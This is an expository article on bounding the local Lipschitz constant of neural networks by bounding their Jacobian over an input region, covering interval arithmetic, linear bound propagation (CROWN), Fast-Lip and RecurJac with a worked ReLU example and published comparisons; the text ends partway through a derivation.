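# Local Lipschitz bounds from bounding a neural network's Jacobian over an input region

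## Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and sound bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output moves at most L times as far as the input. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If the constant is 2, a change of 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 0.2. Researchers use it to prove that small input changes cannot change a classifier's answer, to bound how far a network's performance can drop outside its training data, to stabilize the training of generative networks, and to check that a model treats similar people similarly.

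A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant holds for any two inputs in a chosen region, usually a small ball or box around one input. It can be far smaller than the global constant, because a network that is steep in one place may be almost flat in another. Some networks have only local constants. For example, dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer language models, has no finite global constant because it becomes more sensitive as its input grows (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A local constant is enough for many proofs, such as proving that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. If the classifier scores the correct class above every other class, each margin can be divided by an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of that score difference. Any change to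 the input that is smaller than all of these ratios and the region's radius leaves the answer the same (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018, *RecurJac*).

One family of methods bounds a network's local Lipschitz constant using the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The input region limits which neurons can switch on or off. From those limits, the methods compute a set that contains every Jacobian the network can have in the region. The largest norm of any matrix in this set is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

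### Norms, networks and Jacobians

"How far" depends on a choice of norm. The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the 2-norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the ∞-norm is its largest absolute entry. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow any norm for the input and any other for the output, and define the local Lipschitz constant of f over an open region as the supremum, over all pairs x ≠ y in the region, of

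‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖,

with the output norm on top and the input norm below. For a ball or a box it makes no difference whether the boundary belongs to the region, since a continuous function has the same constant with it or without it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use the ∞-norm on both sides and take as region the ∞-norm ball of radius ε around an input. For an image, this ball contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

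A feedforward network with n layers starts from h₀ = x and alternates two steps:

zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  hᵢ = σ(zᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a weight matrix, bᵢ is a bias vector, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. The entries of zᵢ are the pre-activations of layer i. The last layer has no activation, so the output is f(x) = zₙ. In a ReLU network, σ(t) = max(t, 0), so a neuron with a positive pre-activation is on and outputs that value, while a neuron with a negative one is off and outputs 0. Convolutional layers are also linear, so the same notation covers them.

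The derivative of the ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Collect these derivatives for layer i in a diagonal matrix Dᵢ(x), and the chain rule gives

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁(x) Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

Only the diagonal matrices depend on x. The biases affect J(x) only by helping to determine which neurons are on. The entry of J(x) for a given input and output is a sum over the paths between them whose neurons are all on, with each path contributing the product of its weights. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid or tanh fit the same formula, with diagonal entries that vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues require only that the activation's derivative lie between 0 and some constant.

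A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

| Layer | Weights, row by row | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| First (W₁, b₁) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Second (W₂, b₂) | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0, −4) |
| Output (W₃, b₃) | (1, 2) | 0 |

Write r₁, r₂ for the pre-activations of the first layer and s₁, s₂ for those of the second. Then

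r₁ = x₁ + x₂,  r₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 3,

s₁ = σ(r₁) + σ(r₂),  s₂ = −σ(r₁) + σ(r₂) − 4,

f(x) = σ(s₁) + 2σ(s₂).

The region is the ∞-norm ball of radius 1 or 0.25 around the origin, so each input lies in [−1, 1] or [−0.25, 0.25]. At the point (0.8, −0.6), inside the larger ball, the pre-activations are 0.2 and 4.4 in the first layer, and 4.6 and 0.2 in the second. All four neurons are on, so both diagonal matrices are the identity and the Jacobian is W₃W₂W₁ = (2, −4).

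### Matrix norms and the product bound

To turn a Jacobian into a rate of change one needs its induced norm, the greatest length that the matrix can give to a vector of length at most 1. With the same norm on both sides, three cases have familiar forms:

- for the 1-norm, the largest column sum of absolute values;
- for the 2-norm, the largest singular value, which never exceeds the square root of the sum of all squared entries;
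- for the ∞-norm, the largest row sum of absolute values.

The Jacobian (2, −4) therefore has ∞-norm 6. For example, near (0.8, −0.6), raising x₁ by a small δ and lowering x₂ by δ moves the input by δ in the ∞-norm and raises the output by 6δ.

The oldest bound for networks follows from the product formula. The induced norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has norm at most 1, so multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices gives an upper bound, called the product bound. In the example, the row sums are all 2 in W₁ and W₂, and 3 in W₃, so the product bound in the ∞-norm is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The calculation uses neither the biases nor the region, so the bound is global and stays at 12 however small the ball becomes.

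Since the Jacobian at (0.8, −0.6) has norm 6, the true constant for the ball of radius 1 lies between 6 and 12. The 12 is a sound bound, meaning that it is proved to be at least as large as the true constant. The 6 comes from a sampled point, and the largest norm among any number of sampled points is at most the true constant. On small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, Jordan and Dimakis found that random sampling underestimated the exact constant by 42 percent on average.

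The product bound can be loose because it takes the worst case of each layer separately, and the input change that W₁ stretches most may not come out in the direction that W₂ stretches most. How loose it is depends on the weights and the norm. In the 2-norm, the example's product bound is √2 × √2 × √5, about 4.47. The Jacobian (2, −4) has exactly that Euclidean length, so the bound cannot be improved for the larger ball. No misalignment can arise in this example because W₁ and W₂ stretch every direction equally in the 2-norm, which is seldom true of the weights in trained networks.

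### Why the largest Jacobian norm is the constant

Everything that follows rests on an equality: over a convex region, the local Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. Suppose first that f is differentiable throughout the region. Take two inputs x and y and walk along the straight segment between them. At the point x + t(y − x) the output changes at the rate J(x + t(y − x))(y − x), and adding up these changes gives

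f(y) − f(x) = ∫ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

If the Jacobian's norm is at most K throughout the region, the integrand's length is at most K‖y − x‖, and so is the integral's. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most K. It is also at least the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over the region. There are points where the norm is arbitrarily close to the supremum, and for a step from such a point in the direction that its Jacobian stretches most, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the norm as the step shrinks.

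Convexity matters because it keeps the segment between any two points of the region inside the region. Balls and boxes are always convex. Take the one-input network σ(x) − σ(x − 1), which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between 0 and 1, and stays there. On a region made of the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, its derivative is zero everywhere, but its output differs by 1 between two points barely more than 1 apart, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open region, but they integrate along the segment from x to y in the proof, so their theorem also needs convexity. Luo and colleagues state this condition explicitly.

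### Kinks and the chain rule

ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. The example has a kink at the origin, the centre of its region, where r₁ = 0 and the first neuron switches between off and on. The other pre-activations there are nonzero (r₂ = 3, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = −1). The Jacobian is (1, −1) on the side where the first neuron is off and (2, 0) on the side where it is on, so it does not exist at the origin.

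The standard substitute is the Clarke Jacobian, a set of matrices containing every limit of Jacobians at differentiable points that approach x, along with all weighted averages of those limits. Where the network is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At the origin in the example, it contains every row (1 + t, −1 + t) with t between 0 and 1.

These extra matrices do not change the maximum norm. The norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the matrices averaged, so each member of the Clarke Jacobian has a norm no greater than that of some limit of ordinary Jacobians. The supremum of the norm over differentiable points therefore equals the supremum over all members of the Clarke Jacobians. In the example, every row (1 + t, −1 + t) has ∞-norm 2, the same as the rows at the two ends.

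The integral argument does not yet cover a segment that runs along a kink for its whole length, as the one from (−0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, −0.2) does in the example, because the Jacobian exists nowhere on it. Shifting the segment slightly sideways solves this. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat pieces, so after almost any small shift the segment crosses them at only finitely many points, which do not affect an integral. Because the output is continuous, a small enough shift changes f(y) − f(x) by as little as we like. Jordan and Dimakis prove the result for all Lipschitz continuous functions, using Rademacher's theorem that such functions are differentiable at almost every point.

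In practice, software applies the chain rule instead of computing the Clarke Jacobian from its definition, and uses some value between 0 and 1 for the ReLU's derivative at zero. The result can be wrong even for the identity function, which Jordan and Dimakis write as 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x). Its true derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 and returns 2 at x = 0. If each of the two ReLUs can take any derivative between 0 and 1 at zero, the chain rule yields every number from 0 to 2.

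The mismatch comes from two neurons that switch at the same place. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences with a condition they call general position, which requires that, with d inputs, the points where any k given neurons all have pre-activation zero form a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k. Under this condition, the chain rule produces exactly the Clarke Jacobian at every point if a neuron's derivative at zero is allowed to take every value between 0 and 1. Networks that violate the condition have measure zero among all choices of weights and biases, but they are easy to write down by hand. The example violates it on a wedge of the plane far from the origin, which neither ball reaches. Both first-layer neurons are off there, so s₁ equals its zero bias over the whole wedge instead of along a line.

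An upper bound does not need the condition. At a differentiable point close to a kink, a neuron that is clearly on or off at the kink keeps its state, and a neuron with pre-activation zero at the kink has derivative 0 or 1, both of which the chain rule allows. So the set that the chain rule yields always contains the limits of the true Jacobians. Any extra elements cannot lower the maximum over the set, so a bound on that maximum remains sound. For the same reason, much coarser enclosures also give sound bounds, even if they contain combinations of neuron states that never occur together in the region.

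### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

A ReLU network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns and therefore finitely many Jacobians. Its local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the Jacobians that occur in the region. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it in the 1- or ∞-norm to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network.

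A method that takes less computation ignores which activation patterns occur and bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately. If a matrix U satisfies Uᵢⱼ ≥ |J(x)ᵢⱼ| for every entry and every differentiable point x in the region, then the norm of U is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) gives a short proof for all p-norms, which include the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms.

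Fix a point x and write J for its Jacobian. Choose a vector v of norm 1 that J stretches as much as possible, so that ‖Jv‖ = ‖J‖. Let w be the vector of absolute values of v, which also has norm 1. For each row i,

|(Jv)ᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ| |vⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ wⱼ = (Uw)ᵢ.

The first step is the triangle inequality and the second uses the assumption on U. Every entry of Jv is thus at most as large, in absolute value, as the matching entry of Uw. A p-norm cannot fall when absolute values grow, so

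‖J‖ = ‖Jv‖ ≤ ‖Uw‖ ≤ ‖U‖.

This holds at every point of the region where the network is differentiable. By the equality above, the supremum of ‖J‖ over those points is the Lipschitz constant. The same proof works when the input and output use different p-norms.

Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma in this form by computing a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian, keeping the larger absolute value, and taking the norm of the resulting matrix. Since the lemma requires only that U be large enough, any valid limits on the entries give a sound bound, and tighter limits can lower that bound but never raise it.

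The bound can be too high even when the limit on each entry is exact. In a tiny ball around the origin, the example has only the Jacobians (1, −1) and (2, 0), each with ∞-norm 2, so the true constant is 2. The first entry reaches 2 in absolute value and the second reaches 1, but never at the same point. The smallest U the lemma allows is therefore (2, 1), which has ∞-norm 3. In the 2-norm, discarding the signs can loosen the bound further when there are several outputs. For example, W₁, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), has 2-norm √2, while the matrix of its absolute values has 2-norm 2. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm depend only on absolute values, so with exact limits their bounds are loose only because U combines entries from different points.

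## How the input region limits the activation derivatives

The Jacobian varies with the input only through the activation derivatives, so bounding it over a region starts with finding how much each derivative can vary there. This requires pre-activation bounds, which give each neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input to its activation function, valid for every x in the region.

### Interval arithmetic

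Passing intervals forward through the network bounds the pre-activations with the least computation. Each step starts from known limits on every entry of hᵢ₋₁. The lower limit of a neuron's pre-activation in layer i is the bias plus the weighted sum of these entries, with each entry set to its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. The upper limit uses the opposite choices. Since the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, applying σ to both limits gives limits on hᵢ, which the next layer can use.

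The bounds are exact in the first layer. Over the ∞-norm ball of radius ε around x₀, the pre-activation of a neuron with weights w and bias b takes every value within ε‖w‖₁ of w·x₀ + b. For the example network at radius 1, r₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and r₂ over [1, 5].

The bounds become less precise in later layers because interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent even though they share inputs. The same rule gives s₂ = −σ(r₁) + σ(r₂) − 4 a lower limit of −2 + 1 − 4 = −5. But r₁ reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1) and r₂ falls to 1 only at x = (−1, 1), so no single input does both. The true minimum of s₂ is −3.

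### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks some of this sharing. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines, then substitutes the lines backward, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN.

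To bound one pre-activation in layer k from above, write it as A hₖ₋₁ + c, where A is the neuron's row of Wₖ and c is its bias. For each hidden layer i, collect the slopes of the upper lines in a diagonal matrix Pᵢ and their intercepts in a vector pᵢ, and do the same for the lower lines with Qᵢ and qᵢ, so that

Qᵢzᵢ + qᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ Pᵢzᵢ + pᵢ.

Where A has a positive entry, a larger hᵢ makes the total larger, so the upper line is the safe replacement. Where A has a negative entry, the lower line is. Let A⁺ be A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ be A with its positive entries set to zero. Then

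A hᵢ ≤ B zᵢ + A⁺pᵢ + A⁻qᵢ, where B = A⁺Pᵢ + A⁻Qᵢ.

Substituting zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ gives

A hᵢ + c ≤ (BWᵢ) hᵢ₋₁ + (c + Bbᵢ + A⁺pᵢ + A⁻qᵢ).

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, one layer further back, with BWᵢ as the new A and the second bracket as the new c. Repeating this step back through layer 1 leaves a linear function A x + c of the input, whose maximum over the ball is A x₀ + ε‖A‖₁ + c. For a ball in another p-norm, the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1 replaces the 1-norm. Exchanging the two lines gives the lower limit.

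For s₂ at radius 1, the second neuron of the first layer is always on, so σ(r₂) = r₂. The line over σ(r₁) on [−2, 2] joins (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so σ(r₁) ≤ r₁/2 + 1. Hence

s₂ ≥ −(r₁/2 + 1) + r₂ − 4 = x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 − 2 ≥ −4.

The gain over −5 comes from x₁, which enters r₁ and r₂ with the same sign and partly cancels. The bounds for all four neurons compare as follows:

| Pre-activation | Intervals, radius 0.25 | Intervals, radius 1 | Linear bounds, radius 1 | True range, radius 1 |
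|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| r₂ | [2.5, 3.5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] |
| s₁ | [2.5, 4] | [1, 7] | [1, 6] | [1, 5] |
| s₂ | [−2, −0.5] | [−5, 1] | [−4, 1] | [−3, 1] |

In this example, the tighter limits don't show that any more neurons are always on or always off, but with a different bias they could. If the bias were 0.5 instead of −4, interval bounds would put s₂ in [−0.5, 5.5], while linear bounds would give it a lower limit of 0.5 and prove that the neuron is always on.

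Each layer's lines depend on its pre-activation bounds, which are computed from the lines of earlier layers, so the calculation goes through the layers in order. The bounds of layer 1 determine its lines, a backward pass through those lines gives the bounds of layer 2, and so on. If a ReLU's bounds satisfy l < 0 < u, its upper line is u(t − l)/(u − l), and its lower line can be a·t for any slope a between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, the method in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), sets a = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN sets a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

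Zhang, Weng and colleagues tested the effect of that choice on a 4-layer network for handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer. They used CROWN and Fast-Lin to find a radius within which no change to the image could produce a chosen wrong answer. In the ∞-norm, CROWN's average radius was 0.00997, 21 percent larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00823, but it took 3.57 seconds to compute instead of 1.53.

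CROWN also covers smooth activations. The tanh curve is concave to the right of zero, so on a positive interval the chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On a negative interval, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains zero, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve to the right of zero, at a point found by binary search. Likewise, the lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero. If a point of contact would fall outside the interval, CROWN uses the chord instead.

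Linear bounds require a separate backward pass for every layer. With m layers of n neurons each, the total computation grows as m²n³, while interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. Zhang, Weng and colleagues still computed bounds for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, obtain pre-activation bounds from Lipschitz bounds instead. If a pre-activation, as a function of the input, has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L, it stays within Lε of its value at the centre. A bound for layer i uses only the derivatives of earlier layers, so the method is not circular. In the example, s₂ equals −1 at the origin and its true constant over the larger ball is 2, which yields the exact range, [−3, 1]. A looser bound of 3 would yield [−4, 2]. Xu and Sivaranjani use the 2-norm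 and compute L by semidefinite programming (optimization over matrices) or by a faster closed formula.

### From pre-activation bounds to derivative ranges

Weng and colleagues sort ReLU neurons into three groups using the lower and upper limits, l and u, on each neuron's input. A neuron is always on if l ≥ 0, always off if u ≤ 0, and undecided if l < 0 < u. Always-on and always-off neurons are both called fixed. A limit of exactly zero is not a problem, since a ReLU whose input never goes below zero returns that input.

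Each group has its own range of derivatives. For other activations the same three cases apply, as Zhang and colleagues set out in the RecurJac paper:

| Activation | u ≤ 0 | l ≥ 0 | l < 0 < u |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope κ below zero | κ | 1 | κ to 1 |
| Sigmoid, tanh | σ′(l) to σ′(u) | σ′(u) to σ′(l) | σ′(max(−l, u)) to σ′(0) |

The leaky ReLU returns κt for negative t, with κ between 0 and 1, so its derivative can be zero only if κ = 0. The sigmoid and tanh are steepest at zero and flatten symmetrically on both sides, so their derivative is largest at the point of the interval nearest to zero and smallest at the point farthest from it. At zero, the derivative is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh.

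The derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid peak at zero, so checking only the endpoints of an interval that contains zero can miss the largest derivative. On [1, 2] the derivative of tanh ranges from 0.07 to 0.42, but on [−1, 2] it ranges from 0.07 to 1. Using only the endpoints of [−1, 2] would give an upper limit of 0.42 and make every later bound unsound. Xu and Sivaranjani's closed formula for tanh has this error, although their general definition correctly takes the largest derivative over the whole interval. Their formula for the sigmoid always uses 1/4 as the upper limit, which is sound but loose far from zero. On [2, 3], for instance, the derivative never exceeds 0.11.

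The region can be larger than a small ball. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) applies the idea to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. The input limits come from the data's normalization, so they cover every input the network should receive. Bounds on the current input and the previous hidden state then narrow the range of tanh slopes.

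### Why a smaller region gives a smaller constant

A fixed ReLU neuron contributes a known 0 or 1 to its layer's diagonal matrix of activation derivatives. If k neurons are not fixed, the network has at most 2ᵏ Jacobians in the region. If k = 0, it has only one, so the network is affine over the whole region and its local Lipschitz constant is exactly the norm of that Jacobian. Shrinking the region narrows every true pre-activation range, so neurons that could switch in the larger region may no longer be able to.

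In the example at radius 0.25, the upper limit of s₂ is −0.5, so the second neuron of layer 2 is off. Both r₂ and s₁ stay positive, so only the first neuron of layer 1 can be either on or off. The Jacobian must then be (1, −1) or (2, 0), the two already found around the origin, so the exact local constant is still 2.

At radius 1 the second neuron of layer 2 is undecided as well, and four patterns are possible:

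| First neuron of layer 1 | Second neuron of layer 2 | Jacobian | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (1, −1) | 2 |
| on | off | (2, 0) | 2 |
| off | on | (3, −3) | 6 |
| on | on | (2, −4) | 6 |

All four patterns occur inside the ball, so the exact constant is 6. This is also the global constant, because the only patterns missing from the table have r₂ negative, which forces s₂ below zero, and the Jacobian is then (1, 1) or (0, 0).

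The constant jumps from 2 to 6 as the radius passes 0.5. The largest value of s₂ over a ball of radius ε is 2ε − 1, so the neuron stays off up to radius 0.5. Any larger ball contains points where it is on, so the local constant is then no smaller than the global one. A large network has many such thresholds, one for each neuron that can switch, so its constant can rise in many smaller steps.

With smooth activations, the derivative ranges instead narrow gradually, each shrinking to a single number as the radius goes to zero, and the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. Xu and Sivaranjani observed this convergence in their experiments. For a ReLU network whose centre is not on a kink, the bound becomes exact at some positive radius, once every neuron is fixed. A centre on a kink is an exception. The first neuron of the example is undecided in every ball around the origin,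 so the entry-by-entry bound from the previous section stays at 3 while the true constant is 2.

### How the bounds change with the radius

The true local Lipschitz constant never decreases as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every pair of points in a smaller one. Computed bounds usually follow the same pattern. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower derivative ranges never give a worse bound in their semidefinite program. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes, however, can give a looser bound on a smaller interval. For example, σ(t) − t is never negative. On [−1, 1], the rule gives t as the lower line for σ(t), so the lower bound on σ(t) − t is 0. On the smaller interval [−1, 0.9], the rule gives 0 as the lower line, so the lower bound is only −0.9.

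Zhang and colleagues computed their bound over ∞-norm balls of increasing radius on four networks for digits and small colour photographs. The networks had 5 to 10 layers and used ReLU, leaky ReLU or tanh activations. In each case the bound rose with the radius and then levelled off once every derivative range was as wide as its activation allows. Enlarging the ball further does not change the bound, so the plateau value is a global bound. It was still orders of magnitude below the product bound, because the method uses individual products of weights and their signs, which the norms of whole matrices discard. The experiment used one randomly chosen image per dataset, so it does not show how much the radius at which the bound levels off varies between inputs.

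Results from Shi and colleagues are less favourable to local bounds. They trained a 3-layer ReLU network with 64 neurons per hidden layer on synthetic data with 16 inputs, and bounded its ∞-norm Lipschitz constant over input regions of four different radii. Several of the methods use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
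|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search (mixed-integer program) | 15.49 | 15.71 | 102.64 (time ran out) | 244.47 (time ran out) |
| Intervals with branch and bound | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Linear bounds on the Jacobian | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| The same with branch and bound | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Global semidefinite bound, converted | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
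| Global product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

At radius 0.01, every local method finds the exact constant, which is less than half the product bound. The exact search takes 8 seconds at that radius and 404 seconds at radius 0.05. At 0.1, it reaches its 1,000-second limit and returns only the best upper bound found by then. This slowdown would be expected if more neurons become undecided, since each one can double the number of patterns to check. At radius 0.2, the best local bound, 32.70, is only slightly below the product bound, and the other local methods give bounds above it.

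The semidefinite bound is lower still, even though converting it between norms loosens it. LipSDP, the program that computes it, bounds the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, so Shi and colleagues multiplied its result by the square root of the number of inputs, here 4, to get a valid ∞-norm bound. They give the converted figures for reference only, because LipSDP was not designed for this norm.

### When a computed local bound exceeds a global one

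The true local constant cannot exceed the global one, but a computed local bound can, because the method adds slack, which may be larger than the slack in a global method. The example shows this in the 2-norm at radius 1. Across its four Jacobians, the first entry reaches 3 in absolute value and the second reaches 4, so the best possible entry-by-entry bound is the length of (3, 4), which is 5. This is larger than the product bound of about 4.47 because the 3 and the 4 come from different activation patterns, while the product bound has no slack in this network.

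Larger radii make this more likely. Pre-activation bounds widen from layer to layer, so a method may treat a neuron as undecided even though no input in the region switches it. Each undecided neuron adds slack to the bound, and later layers can multiply that slack. The true local constant also rises toward the global one, which reduces the advantage of a local bound. In the synthetic network, RecurJac's bound rises from 20.25 at radius 0.1 to 65.28 at radius 0.2.

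Both kinds of bound are sound, so the smaller of the two is also sound, and computing a global bound once protects against this failure at every radius. For the synthetic network at radius 0.2, this gives 27.27 instead of 32.70. The exact value at radius 0.05, 15.71, is a lower bound at larger radii because the true constant cannot fall as the ball grows. The true constant therefore lies between 15.71 and 16.30 at radius 0.1, and between 15.71 and 27.27 at radius 0.2.

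## Fast-Lip: multiplying intervals through the chain rule

Once every activation derivative has a range, the chain rule gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018 alongside Fast-Lin, does this for ReLU networks of any depth. Hein and Andriushchenko had bounded local Lipschitz constants a year earlier, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. CLEVER, an earlier method by several of the Fast-Lip researchers, covered deep ReLU networks but estimated the constant from samples, so its result was not a guaranteed bound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Fast-Lip's calculation as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule.

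### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The Jacobian entry for output j and input k is a sum over the hidden neurons,

Jⱼₖ = Σᵢ dᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ = (W₂)ⱼᵢ(W₁)ᵢₖ,

and dᵢ is the activation derivative of neuron i. The always-on neurons have dᵢ = 1, so their products add up to a constant C. The always-off neurons contribute nothing. Each undecided neuron contributes either 0 or pᵢ. The entry is therefore smallest when the undecided neurons with negative products are on and those with positive products are off, and largest in the opposite case. If S⁻ is the sum of the negative products among the undecided neurons and S⁺ the sum of the positive ones, then

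C + S⁻ ≤ Jⱼₖ ≤ C + S⁺,

and |Jⱼₖ| is at most the larger of |C + S⁻| and |C + S⁺|. Sorting the products by sign avoids having to try all 2ᵏ patterns of k undecided neurons.

In the example network, the pre-activation s₂ is the output of a network of this kind. At radius 1, the first neuron of layer 1 is undecided and the second is always on. For the input x₁, their products are −1 and 1, respectively, so C = 1, S⁻ = −1 and S⁺ = 0, and the derivative of s₂ lies in [0, 1]. For x₂, both products are −1, so the derivative lies in [−2, −1].

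Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for other activations. The lower limit multiplies each positive product by the smallest derivative the neuron can have and each negative product by the largest. The upper limit does the reverse.

### Deeper networks

With more layers, Fast-Lip repeats this step. Suppose the calculation starts at the output and has reached some hidden layer, where the derivative of the network's output with respect to one neuron's output lies in [a, b]. Going back through that neuron's ReLU changes the interval as follows:

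- if the neuron is always on, it stays [a, b];
- if the neuron is always off, it becomes 0;
- if the neuron is undecided, it becomes [min(a, 0), max(b, 0)].

The layer's weight matrix then combines these intervals into weighted sums, which are the intervals for the previous layer. A negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval.

At radius 1 in the example, the output weights are 1 and 2, the first neuron of layer 2 is always on and the second is undecided. After the activations of layer 2, the two derivatives are 1 and [0, 2]. Multiplying by W₂ gives

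1 − [0, 2] = [−1, 1] and 1 + [0, 2] = [1, 3]

for the two neurons of layer 1. The first of these neurons is undecided, but its interval already contains zero and does not change. Multiplying by W₁ gives

[−1, 1] + [1, 3] = [0, 4] for x₁ and [−1, 1] − [1, 3] = [−4, 0] for x₂.

The last step uses the result proved in the first section to turn the limits on the Jacobian's entries into a bound on its norm. Here both entries have absolute value at most 4, so the bound in the ∞-norm is 4 + 4 = 8. The exact constant is 6 and the product bound is 12.

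The calculation can also start at the input. The derivatives of s₁ with respect to x₁ and x₂ then lie in [1, 2] and [−1, 0], and those of s₂ lie in [0, 1] and [−2, −1]. Because the second neuron of layer 2 is undecided, the second interval for s₂ widens to [−2, 0]. Adding the intervals for s₁ to twice those for s₂ gives [1, 4] for x₁ and [−5, 0] for x₂, and the bound is 9.

### Why it is cheaper to start at the output

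Weng and colleagues derive the method starting at the input, but they recommend starting at the output because most classifiers have far fewer outputs than inputs. The matrix of intervals then has one row per output and one column per neuron of the current layer, instead of one row per neuron and one column per input.

Certifying a classifier against one wrong class requires only one output, the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. Fast-Lip makes the network compute this difference by replacing the last weight matrix with the correct class's row minus the wrong class's row. For images of 784 pixels and hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, multiplying by one 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix then takes about a million interval multiplications when working back from the output, and about 822 million when working forward from the input. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients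 in training, also starts from the output because this takes fewer multiplications.

The faster order also gives the tighter bound in the example, but this isn't always true. Zhang and colleagues tried both orders in RecurJac, their later method, and usually got slightly tighter bounds when starting from the input. They expected this because pre-activation bounds are narrowest in the early layers. But on a 10-layer network for small colour photographs, one bound took 10.5 seconds starting from the output and at least an hour starting from the input.

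### Where the slack comes from

Four Jacobians occur in the example at radius 1: (1, −1), (2, 0), (3, −3) and (2, −4). The first entry therefore has range [1, 3] and the second [−4, 0]. A method that found these ranges exactly would still return 3 + 4 = 7, so one unit of Fast-Lip's excess over 6 comes from combining the entries and the other from a loose limit on the first entry.

| Bound in the ∞-norm | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1 |
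|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 2 | 6 |
| Exact limits on each entry | 3 | 7 |
| Fast-Lip from the output | 3 | 8 |
| Fast-Lip from the input | 3 | 9 |
| Product bound | 12 | 12 |

Combining entries adds excess because Fast-Lip picks the worst state of an undecided neuron separately for each entry. The first entry reaches 3 only when the first neuron of layer 1 is off, and the second reaches −4 only when that neuron is on. At radius 0.25, this is the only source of excess.

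The limit on the first entry is loose because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, which numerical analysts call the dependency problem. *Interval dependency*, a page in PyUncertainNumber's documentation, gives the example of a number x in [−1, 1]. Its square lies in [0, 1], but multiplying the interval by itself gives [−1, 1], because the product allows one factor to be −1 while the other is 1. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous function if each variable occurs only once in the formula.

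Write d for the derivative of the undecided neuron in layer 1 and t for that of the undecided neuron in layer 2. The first entry of the Jacobian is then

(1 − 2t)d + (1 + 2t).

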